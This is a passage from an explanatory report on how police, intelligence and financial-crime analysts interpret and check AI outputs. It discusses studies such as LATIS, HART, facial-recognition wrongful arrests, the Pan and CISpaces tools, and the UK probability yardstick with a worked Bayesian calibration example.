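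Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the tool shows analysts the factors that matter to their decisions, but the eye-tracking results have other possible explanations. Distance and method contribute most to the scores, so their cells probably had the strongest colours, which the designers used to attract attention. Analysts also know these two features best. An analyst who looks at a dark cell may be weighing it up, or may only be drawn to its colour. The tracker recorded nothing when an analyst turned to another database, where she may have done most of her thinking.

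Lower down the list, the analysts stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at the columns for distance and method. Some may have been using these features to search for links that the overall score had ranked too low.

The analysts opened the matrix 279 times, and 260 of those times they compared the index offence with a single other crime. In 12 of the 16 sessions they opened it at least ten times. Woodhams and colleagues take this as evidence of partial trust, meaning that analysts used the ranking to choose candidates and then tested them with their traditional method. This describes the group fairly, but individual analysts worked very differently. The table shows how many times each analyst opened the matrix and the total time it stayed open.

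| Analyst | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 times, 6 min | 24 times, 17 min | 29 times, 21 min |
| P2 | 19 times, 8 min | 22 times, 7 min | 20 times, 4 min |
| P3 | 29 times, 78 min | 22 times, 60 min | 22 times, 89 min |
| P4 | 4 times, 47 min | once, 19 sec | once, 11 sec |
| P5 | 9 times, 7 min | 11 times, 8 min | did not take part |
| P6 | 38 times, 129 min | 18 times, 72 min | did not take part |

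P3 and P6 account for about 77% of the time the matrix was open. In the last session P2 opened it 20 times for about 11 seconds each, which is long enough to confirm a hunch about one behaviour but not to read a hundred columns. P4 used it for 47 minutes in the first session and then almost stopped using it. P4 may have found the other databases more useful or started to rely on the ranking alone, and the click log can't show which. Relying on the ranking alone would be a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

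The average opening lasted 2.5 minutes in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a more complicated first case and partly to growing familiarity. But P5 and P6 missed the third session. For the four people who attended all three, the average fell from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6, so there is little evidence that familiarity steadily shortened the openings.

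In the questionnaires, the analysts rated LATIS highest for ease of use and ease of learning. They were more divided about its usefulness, especially about whether it made them more productive. Overall scores rose from one session to the next although the tool stayed the same, so some early complaints may have arisen because the tool was new to them.

Few of the written or spoken comments came from more than one person. One analyst liked seeing the features side by side instead of running a separate search for each, and one said the colours drew attention to key information. Three wanted to hide matrix columns that did not interest them. Another wanted to remove features from the ranked list if they were irrelevant to the case.

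In that last request, the analyst disputes what the system treats as relevant, which is the sort of challenge that Baber and colleagues found missing from most AI tools. But hiding the cell would not remove the feature from the score, so the probability she read would still depend partly on something she could no longer see. To act on her objection, LATIS would have to recalculate the ranking without that feature and show her both versions.

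LATIS also has a radar plot, a web-shaped chart for comparing several crimes on the five features. During the study it displayed incorrect data. The analysts noticed and told the researchers, who discarded the results for that part of the screen. This is better evidence of careful reading than the eye tracking, because spotting a wrong value requires some idea of the right one. However, the error was accidental, so there is no record of how many analysts noticed it, how long they took, or how many wrong plots they accepted first. The agency could repeat the study with deliberate errors and count how many the analysts catch.

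None of this shows whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. No analysts worked with the coloured cells hidden for comparison, and the researchers did not measure how often the analysts identified the right crimes. P3, who spent nearly four hours in the matrix, may have done no better than P4. Two of the authors work for the National Crime Agency, which also helped to fund the study, and managers in the analysts' own section reviewed the findings. Outsiders could hardly have used such sensitive cases without the agency's help, but the people who built and commissioned LATIS also evaluated it, so an independent team should measure the analysts' accuracy.

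### What investigators ask for

Some of the same researchers had earlier interviewed twelve people from three teams at an unnamed UK law enforcement agency about what they would want from an AI system. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the interviews produced 827 separate requirements. The planned system's functions are confidential, but the paper says investigators wanted it to handle large volumes of data, be accurate, justify its output by giving reasons, earn trust and adapt as offenders change their behaviour.

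The investigators wanted something short. One asked for a summary of what the tool had found, with a few key elements to go back and review. This would suit an investigator better than a chart of feature contributions, because it points her to evidence she can judge without understanding the model. She could also catch some errors that she would miss with a fluent summary alone, if she had time to follow the references.

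Another participant wanted a confidence score beside the summary, and preferred a tool that flagged uncertain outputs. Nowack and colleagues suggest that the score could use the phrases of the UK's "probability yardstick", a scale for intelligence assessments that runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain". These phrases would help only if someone had calibrated the score against known cases. Otherwise, their familiarity would make an arbitrary number seem more reliable than it was.

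Several participants said that a person would have to review the results, and some offered to explain their corrections so that the system could learn from them. One had used a tool that identified material correctly but also produced many false positives, and had never seen an automated tool that was as effective as reading the material. Another would not trust a system until he had used it himself. One investigator valued accuracy more than speed, and took accuracy to mean understanding context as a person would, which an error rate only partly measures. Two participants considered ease of use most important.

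These are opinions about a system that did not yet exist. The agency did not allow recordings, so the published remarks come from the interviewers' notes. The follow-up paper, *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026), reports that investigators made some of the AI-specific requests, including the one for justifications, only after prompting. They rarely mentioned ideas such as "prediction" until the researchers had explained them. Most people will say yes if asked whether they would like reasons, so the interviews are better evidence of what investigators find acceptable than of what they would use when busy.

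### From a wish list to a system

Alrajeh and colleagues say the project was about online sexual offences against children, and describe how the team turned the interviews into a prototype. They report eleven investigators and 557 distinct goals, while the other paper reports twelve investigators and 827 requirements. Both papers give the same scores for how well the researchers agreed on each of the first eleven sets of notes, so they evidently draw on the same interviews.

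The team broke broad goals into smaller ones until it could make a single party responsible for each. Of the 30 goals it kept for the prototype, it assigned 15 to machine-learning models, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators. Some goals were hard to break down because they depended on terms such as "high harm", which investigators interpreted differently. The team had to connect each term to things that a trained reader could mark in a chat log or forum post. An investigator who receives a "high harm" alert therefore needs to know the definition before she reads the reasons, or she may agree with an explanation that uses the term in a different sense from hers.

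Each model estimates the probability that a passage of text contains a particular feature. The team put *recall* (the share of true cases that a model finds) ahead of *precision* (the share of flagged passages that are correct), because it considered a missed suspect worse than a false alarm. This led to false alarms for one feature with only 72 labelled examples. A language model called BERT found every true case in the test, but its precision was only 62%. A second type of model, which learns logical rules, also found every true case and had 83% precision. With so few examples, neither model is likely to maintain perfect recall in practice.

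At 62% precision, an investigator with 100 flagged passages would have to reject about 38. The explanation for each flag should therefore help her reject false ones quickly without discarding a real case. Besides the reasons for the flag, she would need to see what counted against it, or at least the surrounding messages.

The design requires the software to produce an explanation with each prediction and to keep a record before anyone acts. An investigator must also validate the prediction and sign it off. Alrajeh and colleagues don't report whether investigators could follow the explanations, so the prototype shows that a team can plan for explanations, but not yet that they work. They model the investigator's review as an assumption about how people will behave, which the software relies on but cannot guarantee.

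### HART and the missing reasons

The same assumption matters even more when a tool gives a result with little or no explanation. In the late 2010s, Durham Constabulary tried the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) on people in custody. It rated their risk of reoffending within two years as high if it predicted a serious offence, moderate if it predicted a less serious one, and low if it predicted none. The force wanted to identify people at moderate risk for Checkpoint, a programme that let some of them avoid prosecution if they met its conditions. Durham no longer uses HART, but forces could easily buy other tools that have the same problem.

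HART was a *random forest*, a model made of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree used facts about the person, such as their age and number of recorded offences, to assign one of the three categories. Each tree had one vote, and the category with the most votes became the output. Suppose that 240 of 500 votes are for "moderate", 230 for "high" and 30 for "low". The output is "moderate", the same as if all 500 votes had been for "moderate", so a custody officer who sees only the category cannot tell that "high" was ten votes behind.

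The officer could read any one of the trees in the random forest, but no single tree produced the result, and reading all of them would not give her a reason she could use. A supplier could help explain the result by showing how the trees voted, or by changing one detail at a time to see whether the category changes. This would help her question the result, but it would not show whether the model was right about the person in custody.

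To disagree sensibly, the officer would also need to know what information the model was given. If she knew that a man had been in trouble in Newcastle the month before, she would have good reason to treat him as a higher risk than the model predicted, but only if that information did not already include the incident.

### Why a second look at a face adds so little

Facial recognition seems to avoid this problem because the officer can look at both pictures. The software gives her a possible match and a similarity score, and she decides whether the faces are the same. She may feel she doesn't need an explanation.

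Early evidence came from the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then at Essex University, observed some of the trials and reported in 2019. The New Statesman gives Murray's figures for six trials, in which eight of 42 matches were correct, an error rate of 81%. It adds that police never apprehended four of those eight people, so it is unclear how anyone confirmed those matches. The figures describe old software and are poor evidence about today's error rates, but they show why officers could not safely treat an alert as an identification.

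When a live camera flags someone, the officer can at least ask the person who they are. This checks the match independently, but it puts the burden on the innocent person. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that Metropolitan Police officers questioned Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification. He later brought a High Court challenge to the force's use of live facial recognition.

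In a *retrospective* search, police compare a picture from CCTV or social media with stored photographs, usually without the person present. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the police national database, which holds over 19 million custody photographs. If only one photograph in a million looked enough like the suspect to convince a careful officer, the database would contain 19 of them, and good software would put them near the top of the list.

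The officer who then compares the two pictures will see a strong resemblance, because the software selected the photograph for that reason. She can still usefully rule people out, for example if the suspect has a scar and the man in the photograph doesn't. But if she thinks the faces look alike, she has mostly repeated the search. She needs evidence that the software didn't use, such as a fingerprint, phone records or proof that the man was in the right city.

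According to Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026), the College of Policing tells officers to treat matches as "investigative leads only". In practice, forces have relied heavily on human review. Wilding found that forces lobbied for a lower similarity threshold on the national database because it produced more leads, although they knew it also produced more false matches, especially for women and people of colour. They argued that the risk was small because people would make the final decision about an arrest. A lower threshold makes forces depend more on those people, and it also makes their task harder because they have more lookalikes to reject.

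South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences after he appeared 32nd in a list of suggested matches. Officers can have good reasons to pass over the first 31 names, since some of those people may have been in prison or much too old. But an explanation of the 32nd match would not include those reasons. Only the officer who worked down the list could give them, and would need to have recorded them.

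Facial recognition still accounts for only a minority of police identifications in London. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained figures for the year to March 2025, which the New Statesman published. Police identified 10,431 people from images of unknown suspects, 2,126 of them through facial recognition. Neville argues that forces should spend more on staff who are good at recognising faces. He has an interest in that argument because he founded the Met's unit of "super recognisers", officers with exceptional memories for faces, and still trains them. His figures also do not show how many identifications by either method were wrong.

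### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he had never been. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that a retrospective facial recognition search had matched his custody photograph to CCTV footage of the suspect. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, asked Hampshire officers to arrest him.

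Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The officers still took him into custody, where he waited for nearly ten hours. He says that when the Thames Valley officers arrived to interview him, they told him they had known he wasn't the suspect once they compared the footage with his picture. He also says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Both men had curly hair and were of south Asian heritage.

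A spokesperson for the force told Wilding and Booth that the arrest rested on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the match, and denied that it was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling. In its reply to Choudhury's complaint, however, the force accepted that bias in the technology might have led to the arrest. These statements are compatible, because the software may have been more likely to produce a false match for an Asian man, and the officers may then have compared the two pictures and agreed with it. In that case the officers would have made a decision of their own, but their assessment would have added very little to the software's match.

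Gould, who is Choudhury's solicitor, lists warning signs that he says the officers disregarded:

- Choudhury lived more than 100 miles from the crime.
- He had no convictions. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.
- The photograph was more than four years old when the burglary took place.
- The resemblance was generic, and the officers overlooked clear differences between the two faces.

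Gould is arguing one side of a legal claim, and the police may have had information that he doesn't mention. Distance alone proves little, since burglars can travel to commit crimes. But the first three facts were easy to find, and none of them depends on anyone's opinion of whether two faces match. Together they gave the officers good reason to make inquiries before an arrest, such as checking where Choudhury had been that day.

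A technical explanation of the match would probably not have helped. If the software had highlighted the hair and eyes as the source of the similarity, the officers could have looked at them, seen the same likeness and become more confident. A plain notice beside the match would have been more useful, giving the date of the photograph, the reason it was in the database, the distance from Choudhury's home to the crime and his place in the list of candidates. The similarity score leaves out this information, and a force could add it without knowing how the supplier's model works.

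Thames Valley Police could also have asked someone better qualified to compare the faces. Neville told the New Statesman that the force has about 40 trained super recognisers and consulted none of them before the arrest. They might well have spotted the differences. But the software is designed to find lookalikes, so even an expert could be misled if she saw only the picture it chose. It would be safer to show her several similar faces without marking the software's choice.

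Nobody told Choudhury on the night of his arrest that software had suggested him. He assumed an officer had picked him out because of his race and hair. According to Wilding, Choudhury learned about the match about a week later, after he complained. Two other solicitors told Wilding they were working on claims over wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people who never learn of a match have no reason to ask a lawyer about it.

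Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, a notice from his barrister's chambers, Doughty Street Chambers. The force apologised for his distress. But an officer told him there was no need to raise his case for wider learning within the organisation, Wilding and Booth report, because the force was already reviewing its use of facial recognition at a strategic level. A strategic review could change the software or the threshold without establishing why the officers who compared the two photographs thought they showed the same man.

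## How defence and intelligence analysts use outputs and brief them to decision-makers

The police could check whether Alvi Choudhury was in Milton Keynes on the day of the burglary. Intelligence analysts often face questions that nobody can settle this way. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a checkable answer, such as where the enemy's tanks are. A mystery, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, depends on what people will choose to do, so an analyst can only predict it.

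A single assessment can contain both. An analyst can check the classifier's count of forty vehicles at the foreign depot against the images, but she can't look up why the vehicles are there, which is what the minister wants to know.

### From a count of vehicles to competing hypotheses

The unit at the depot may be about to move, on exercise or parked for show. Analysts often compare such possibilities with *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method set out by Richards Heuer of the CIA. They draw up a table of hypotheses and evidence, and mark how well each item fits each hypothesis. An invented table for the depot might look like this:

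| Evidence | About to move | Holding an exercise | Parked for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty vehicles where there were ten | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fuel tankers arrive at night | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| The army announced an exercise months ago | Fits, if it was a cover story | Fits | Fits |
| Hospitals near the border appeal for blood donors | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |

The vehicle count is the only item that came from the AI system, and it fits all three hypotheses, so she has to rely on other evidence, such as the appeal for blood, to choose between them. A heatmap of the pixels the classifier identified as vehicles would help her check the count, but it would add nothing to the rest of the table.

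She also needs to know what the classifier couldn't detect. If cloud covered most of the depot last week, there may have been forty vehicles all along.

Analysts can also misunderstand what a label means. Dstl traces the categories in ImageNet, a widely used set of training images, to a 1985 word database that drew on American texts mostly published around 1961. Those categories were chosen long before small drones were flown over battlefields. An analyst who sees the label "truck" should find out what the people who labelled the training images counted as a truck.

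Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* that evidence is often second-hand or contradictory, and that analysts rarely record how they got from the evidence to a hypothesis. One analyst told them that a single piece of information can arrive in several versions and look like several pieces. If four news agencies repeat one newspaper's story about blood donors, the table should have one row for it. A tool that lists the four stories as separate support, each with its own score, would make the analyst more confident for no good reason. The analyst needs the tool to show where each item originally came from.

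### What six defence analysts had to defend

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven Defence Intelligence analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, but excluded one interview because that analyst had a significantly different role. The other six worked on subjects such as cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. A single interviewer used the Critical Decision Method, asking each analyst to describe a memorable piece of analysis from start to finish. One researcher then sorted the analysts' remarks into themes, and the analysts checked diagrams of their own cases.

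Their accounts had a lot in common. The work starts with something like a customer's question or an unusual event. The analyst works out what the customer really needs to know and forms a first story by intuition, which fills some of the gaps. She then follows lines of inquiry that test the story. If an insight survives criticism, it becomes a claim in a written product. New events can send her back to the start at any point.

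Four of the six said they put their hypotheses to colleagues, who looked for anything missing and asked how much a finding mattered. Three of them, and one other, said they recorded the judgements behind a claim and any caveats, with an audit trail back to the source reports. An analyst who relies on an AI output therefore has to defend it to a sceptical colleague well before a minister sees it, which would be hard if she could say only that the system had found a link.

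However, the interviews were about past pieces of analysis, so they are weak evidence about explanations of AI. Hepenstal and colleagues write that analysts must be able to explain the evidence for a claim, but they take this from earlier work on accountability, not from what the six analysts said.

Hepenstal and colleagues base their design advice on how people become experts. An analyst who reads reports about a port every day learns what is normal there and notices when a ship does something odd. Software that extracts names and places from those reports into a database would save her a lot of reading, but she might stop learning what is normal. They want such a tool to present its data so that she still learns about the subject, and to show which lines of inquiry it has followed.

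They haven't measured whether analysts who read less become worse at spotting odd events, but the concern is reasonable and also applies to explanations. An analyst who knows the port can reject a plausible but wrong explanation of why the system flagged a ship, while a colleague who has only ever seen the flags may have to trust it.

### Telling analysts where a search stopped

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, tested the effect of letting analysts see how a system handled their question. Their tool, Pan, answers questions in ordinary English about the data in an investigation. They designed it around 658 questions inferred from interviews with four analysts about earlier cases.

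Ten analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service took part, each with at least three years' experience. In the exercise, they had to suggest who owned a phone used to text "I'll buy the gun" to a criminal with links to a gang. All ten saw a graph of the people, phones and companies that Pan returned. Five could also read a description of what Pan had tried to do with each question and what limits it had applied.

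Those limits were easy to miss. If an analyst asked what was "associated" with a person, Pan returned only direct links. If she asked about "connections", it searched for the shortest path between two things and stopped after three links. One analyst with the descriptions assumed at first that an empty result meant there was no path, then read the description and said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." Another, who had no descriptions, assumed that Pan would return every indirect link, so she discounted a key suspect.

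The researchers counted remarks and long pauses and compared the rates in the two groups. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in the expected direction if the descriptions had no effect.

| Measure | Result with descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks that showed understanding of the system | More | 0.042 |
| Remarks that showed misunderstanding of the system | Fewer | 0.005 |
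| Pauses of more than three minutes between questions | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Remarks that showed understanding of the case | No clear difference | 0.485 |
| Remarks that showed misunderstanding of the case | No clear difference | 0.364 |

The analysts with descriptions also reached a hypothesis faster. But a strict correction for running five tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and the result in the first row would no longer be significant. That result is also the least surprising, because analysts counted as understanding the system if they repeated what they had just read, such as that the search stops after three links.

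The study can't show whether the descriptions made anyone more accurate, because all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis and the invented evidence was too thin to confirm any of their hypotheses. Because of the pandemic, the analysts worked by video call and asked a researcher to put their questions to Pan, so they didn't use the tool as they would in practice.

Even so, the descriptions were useful because they showed the analysts where the system had stopped searching, which a chart of feature contributions can't do. The same reason applies well beyond Pan. A note that the search covered three links, or that the satellite captured only half the depot, shows the analyst where something might be missing. Such a note is also far easier for a developer to write than a faithful explanation of a neural network.

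### A tool for arguing about the evidence

Toniolo and colleagues built CISpaces, a tool to support analysts' reasoning, with sponsorship from the US Army Research Laboratory and the Ministry of Defence. The analyst draws a map of statements and marks which support or contradict each other. The software works out which statements can be combined consistently into a hypothesis. It also prompts her with questions about common kinds of argument, such as whether a laboratory whose opinion she relies on has the right expertise.

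In one fictional example, people and livestock fall ill around the city of Kish, and a pumping station explodes. One hypothesis is that bacteria in the water reacted with chlorine and released an explosive gas. Another is that someone planted a bomb containing toxic chemicals, which poisoned the water supply. The first hypothesis explains the illness only if the emergency services were giving people local water. The analyst traces that claim to a year-old crisis report, so she marks the claim as doubtful. The software then withdraws every conclusion that depended on it. The gas may still explain the explosion, but she now needs another explanation for the illness.

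This is close to the kind of challenge Baber and colleagues wanted analysts to be able to make. It is easier to support here than with an image classifier, because the analyst drew the links herself and the software only works out what follows from them.

The researchers evaluated CISpaces by showing a ten-minute video of it to six British and American analysts, who then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. None of the analysts used the tool. They mostly agreed that it would be useful, and some liked being able to see rival hypotheses side by side. Their main worry was the time it would take. One analyst expected the diagrams to make the work take ten times as long, "and time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Several thought it would suit long-term strategic analysis, and some suggested using it for training.

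Six analysts gave their opinions of a video of CISpaces. Toniolo and colleagues say they have evidence that analysts benefit from the tool, but these opinions show only that the analysts liked what they saw. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of what would make analysts adopt CISpaces. It suggested that the tool would seem less useful if it seemed easier to use, which they sensibly attribute to the small sample.

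One analyst defined a robust analysis as one with an audit trail of the conclusion and how it developed, and another wanted the report to give the uncertainty and the possible alternatives. Both answers are close to what the Defence Intelligence analysts described in their interviews, although the two groups were talking about different things.

An audit trail can contain too much information, or the wrong information. In 2022 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published a study of how analysts and machine learning could work together. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, and recommended tailoring them to the user's expertise. It also found that how analysts handle an output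 depends heavily on the setting they work in. For example, an analyst sorting thousands of messages would mostly want to know how many important ones the filter misses, while an analyst writing a report on one recorded call would want to hear the passage the system transcribed.

Dstl adds that analysts compare a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and so learn about the system as well as the world. If they can't tell how the system reached its answer, they trust it less and work more slowly. Some told Dstl that working with certain AI systems felt like babysitting "a narrow-minded genius". Dstl gives no figures for this, and admits that its experiments were less helpful than it had hoped. In military work, people rarely find out what a different decision would have led to.

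### Likelihood and confidence

When the analyst briefs a minister, she has to explain her own judgement, using the AI output as one piece of evidence. The rules for doing this grew out of the Iraq war. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, recall that Lord Butler's 2004 review criticised several key judgements about Iraq's weapons for not reflecting the limits of the intelligence behind them. In response, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The post is in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, and its holder leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government.

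PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) introduces two frameworks that analysts use to describe uncertainty. The *probability yardstick* describes how likely a statement is to be true or an event is to happen. *Analytical confidence ratings* describe the strengths and limits of a judgement. According to PHIA, confidence can also indicate how easily a judgement might change.

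It is easy to confuse likelihood with confidence. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 70% in each of two countries. She bases the first judgement on years of reporting from several independent sources, and the second on only one recent report. Both coups are "likely", but she should have much less confidence in the second judgement, because one more report could change it completely.

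Under PHIA's common standards, analysts should also separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. An AI output has elements of both. The count of forty vehicles looks like information, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that these vehicles resemble the ones in the training pictures. If the minister's decision depends on the count, the analyst should state that assumption.

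### Why a score of 0.8 does not mean "likely"

Suppose the classifier labels one vehicle at the depot a missile launcher, with a score of 0.8. If that score were a true probability, the correct term on the yardstick would be "highly likely" (roughly 80% to 90%), not "likely" (roughly 55% to 75%). But the score may not be a true probability at this depot.

The supplier might have tested the classifier on pictures of large vehicles, half of which were launchers. Of the vehicles that scored about 0.8, 80% turned out to be launchers, so the score was calibrated on that test. At the depot, however, the analyst has good reason to think that only one large vehicle in ten is a launcher. She can correct for this with Bayes' rule:

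Odds after seeing the score = odds before seeing it × strength of the evidence

In the test, the odds of a launcher were 1 to 1 before anyone saw the score and 4 to 1 afterwards, so a score of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4. At the depot, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same score raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. On the yardstick, it is "unlikely" that the vehicle is a launcher.

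This calculation assumes that the classifier works as well at the depot as it did in the test. If there is snow on the ground, or the army has started using a new lorry, the figure of 4 may also be wrong. The analyst can't always put a number on that doubt, but she can reflect it in her confidence rating.

The minister also asked whether there would be an attack, which is a different question from whether a vehicle is a launcher. Suppose that other sources raise the probability of a launcher to a genuine 80%. If the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack when a launcher is present, and almost none otherwise, the probability of an attack is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is a "realistic possibility". If she had used the classifier's 0.8 as the probability of an attack, she would have reported double the correct figure.

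Hughes and colleagues propose a standard way to report a model's uncertainty to decision-makers. Analysts would use technical measures, such as error rates, and details of the training data to assess the model's accuracy and past consistency. They would combine these two assessments into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose the yardstick term and write the confidence statement.

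A time-poor minister would welcome a single rating, and past consistency should count towards it. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which models became less accurate over time in 91% of cases. But they give no formula for combining the two, and the analyst can't tell from a single rating whether a model is inaccurate or only untested on recent data. She could also count one weakness twice, by choosing a lower yardstick term and then lowering her confidence. The launcher example suggests she would do better to correct the probability first, wherever she has the figures to do so, and then use the confidence rating for the doubts that remain.

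### What senior officials wanted to know

The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues, who also work with CETaS. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions about a threat to an election, using outputs from an imaginary classifier.

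The officials questioned the AI-based intelligence much harder than they normally question other sources. They were more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to determine its cause. They would let AI-based intelligence start an investigation or direct the search for more information, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from interpretable sources.

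Their caution about causes makes sense, because an event is usually closer to a puzzle that someone can check. But a classifier may not make the difference obvious. In an election, "these accounts posted the same words within a minute" describes an event, while "a foreign state runs these accounts" is a claim about who caused it. A classifier could give either label a score of 0.8, and the analyst would have to point out that the second involves a much bigger inference. Labels that describe events aren't always reliable either, as the launcher example showed.

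Corroboration helps only if the other source is independent. Suppose a team of analysts compiled the list of fake accounts used to train the classifier. If the same team then agrees with the classifier's output on a new account, this gives the minister little independent evidence, because the output already reflects the team's judgement. Hughes and colleagues add that checking an output by hand can use up the time the AI system saved.

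The exercise was small, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. No second group received the same intelligence without the AI label, so it is hard to know how much of the scrutiny was due to AI and how much to the thin evidence in an invented scenario. The researchers also didn't measure whether the officials' distrust led to better decisions.

Officials who distrust AI too much could also do harm. Hughes and colleagues argue that if an AI tool can find patterns that people would miss, an agency that refuses to use it breaks its own standard of comprehensive coverage. They also warn about *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information received. A minister who sees an early AI-based report of an imminent attack might stay worried after analysts have concluded that the risk is lower.

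People in the study disagreed about how much to tell decision-makers. Interviewees generally thought that most reports need only mention that AI played a part, because the analyst is responsible for weighing the technical measures. They also worried that details about a tool might lead readers to give it too much weight. In the exercise, a few officials asked for much more, such as how developers had trained the model and how it had performed before. These more technical officials led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

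Hughes and colleagues recommend a report that anyone can read, with technical details available on request and an optional expert briefing shortly before an important meeting. This would serve the confident officials well, but the participant who knew little about AI might never ask for the technical details, or know what to look for in them. The main report should therefore include at least one plain sentence about what depends on the AI output, which a minister can use without knowing anything about machine learning, such as "If the classifier is wrong about the launchers, we would judge an attack highly unlikely."

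### Operators and commanders

Hughes and colleagues left tactical and operational decisions out of their study, so their findings may not apply to a commander in the field, who may have only minutes to act and no expert to consult.

The Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of five ethical principles in its 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The principle requires people to understand the AI systems they work with, and their outputs, well enough for their role. The policy says that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, but that the ministry should still be able to audit either the system or its outputs. JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in 2024, turns the principles into rules for its staff.

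The operator of an imagery tool needs to know when the tool fails, such as in snow or at a steep camera angle, and how to tell that it is failing. The commander, like a senior investigator, mainly needs to know what else supports the output. He should also work out what he would do differently if the output were wrong.

Dstl says that AI can cut a decision cycle from days or weeks to minutes, but that people spend some of the time saved working out why the system gave its answer. Commanders who cut that step short decide faster but lose the chance to catch a mistake. They can do some of the work in advance by training with the tool on cases where it was wrong, so that they know which outputs to question.

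## How financial-crime analysts turn alerts into reports of suspicion

Bank staff who look for money laundering follow a fixed sequence of steps, and the law makes one named person responsible for the last step. A dozen small transfers and a payment abroad can start the sequence, whether the customer is a football club treasurer or a money launderer.

### From an alert to a report

*Transaction monitoring* is software that checks accounts and payments for signs of crime, using fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. A rule might raise an alert when ten new people pay into an account in one day and most of the money leaves within 24 hours. Anyone who reads that rule can see why the account was flagged. A model can find patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for, but the bank then has to produce a separate explanation for the alert.

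The most common type of model in UK finance is gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. An investigator could not read all the trees in such a model, just as Durham's custody officers could not read every tree in HART.

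The investigator who picks up the alert looks at what the customer told the bank about his job and income, how he has used the account before, who paid him and who received the money. If she finds an innocent explanation, she closes the alert and records why. Otherwise she passes it to the bank's reporting officer, known in law as the *nominated officer*.

The bank's reporting officer decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the officer sends a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA) through an online portal, and must avoid tipping off the customer. If the bank still holds the money and making the payment could itself count as money laundering, the officer can ask the agency for a *defence against money laundering*, which protects the bank from prosecution if it makes the payment.

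The latest annual total, for the year to March 2025, was 866,616 reports. That was 0.6% fewer than the year before, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a notice from the IPA, the insolvency practitioners' professional body. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports a peak of about 901,000 in 2021–22. Banks sent 725,382 of the latest year's reports through the portal, 84% of the total, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

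The total included 57,666 requests for a defence. The agency took 2.8 days on average to decide them, and the requests led to suspects being denied a record £382.6m, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### What the law means by suspicion

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money commits an offence if she does not report it. The Act does not define suspicion. The usual definition comes from the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006), an appeal against a conviction for helping someone keep the proceeds of crime. LCCSA's *R v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva (2006)* (2006) notes that the charge fell under an older law, the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Courts have since applied the definition to the 2002 Act.

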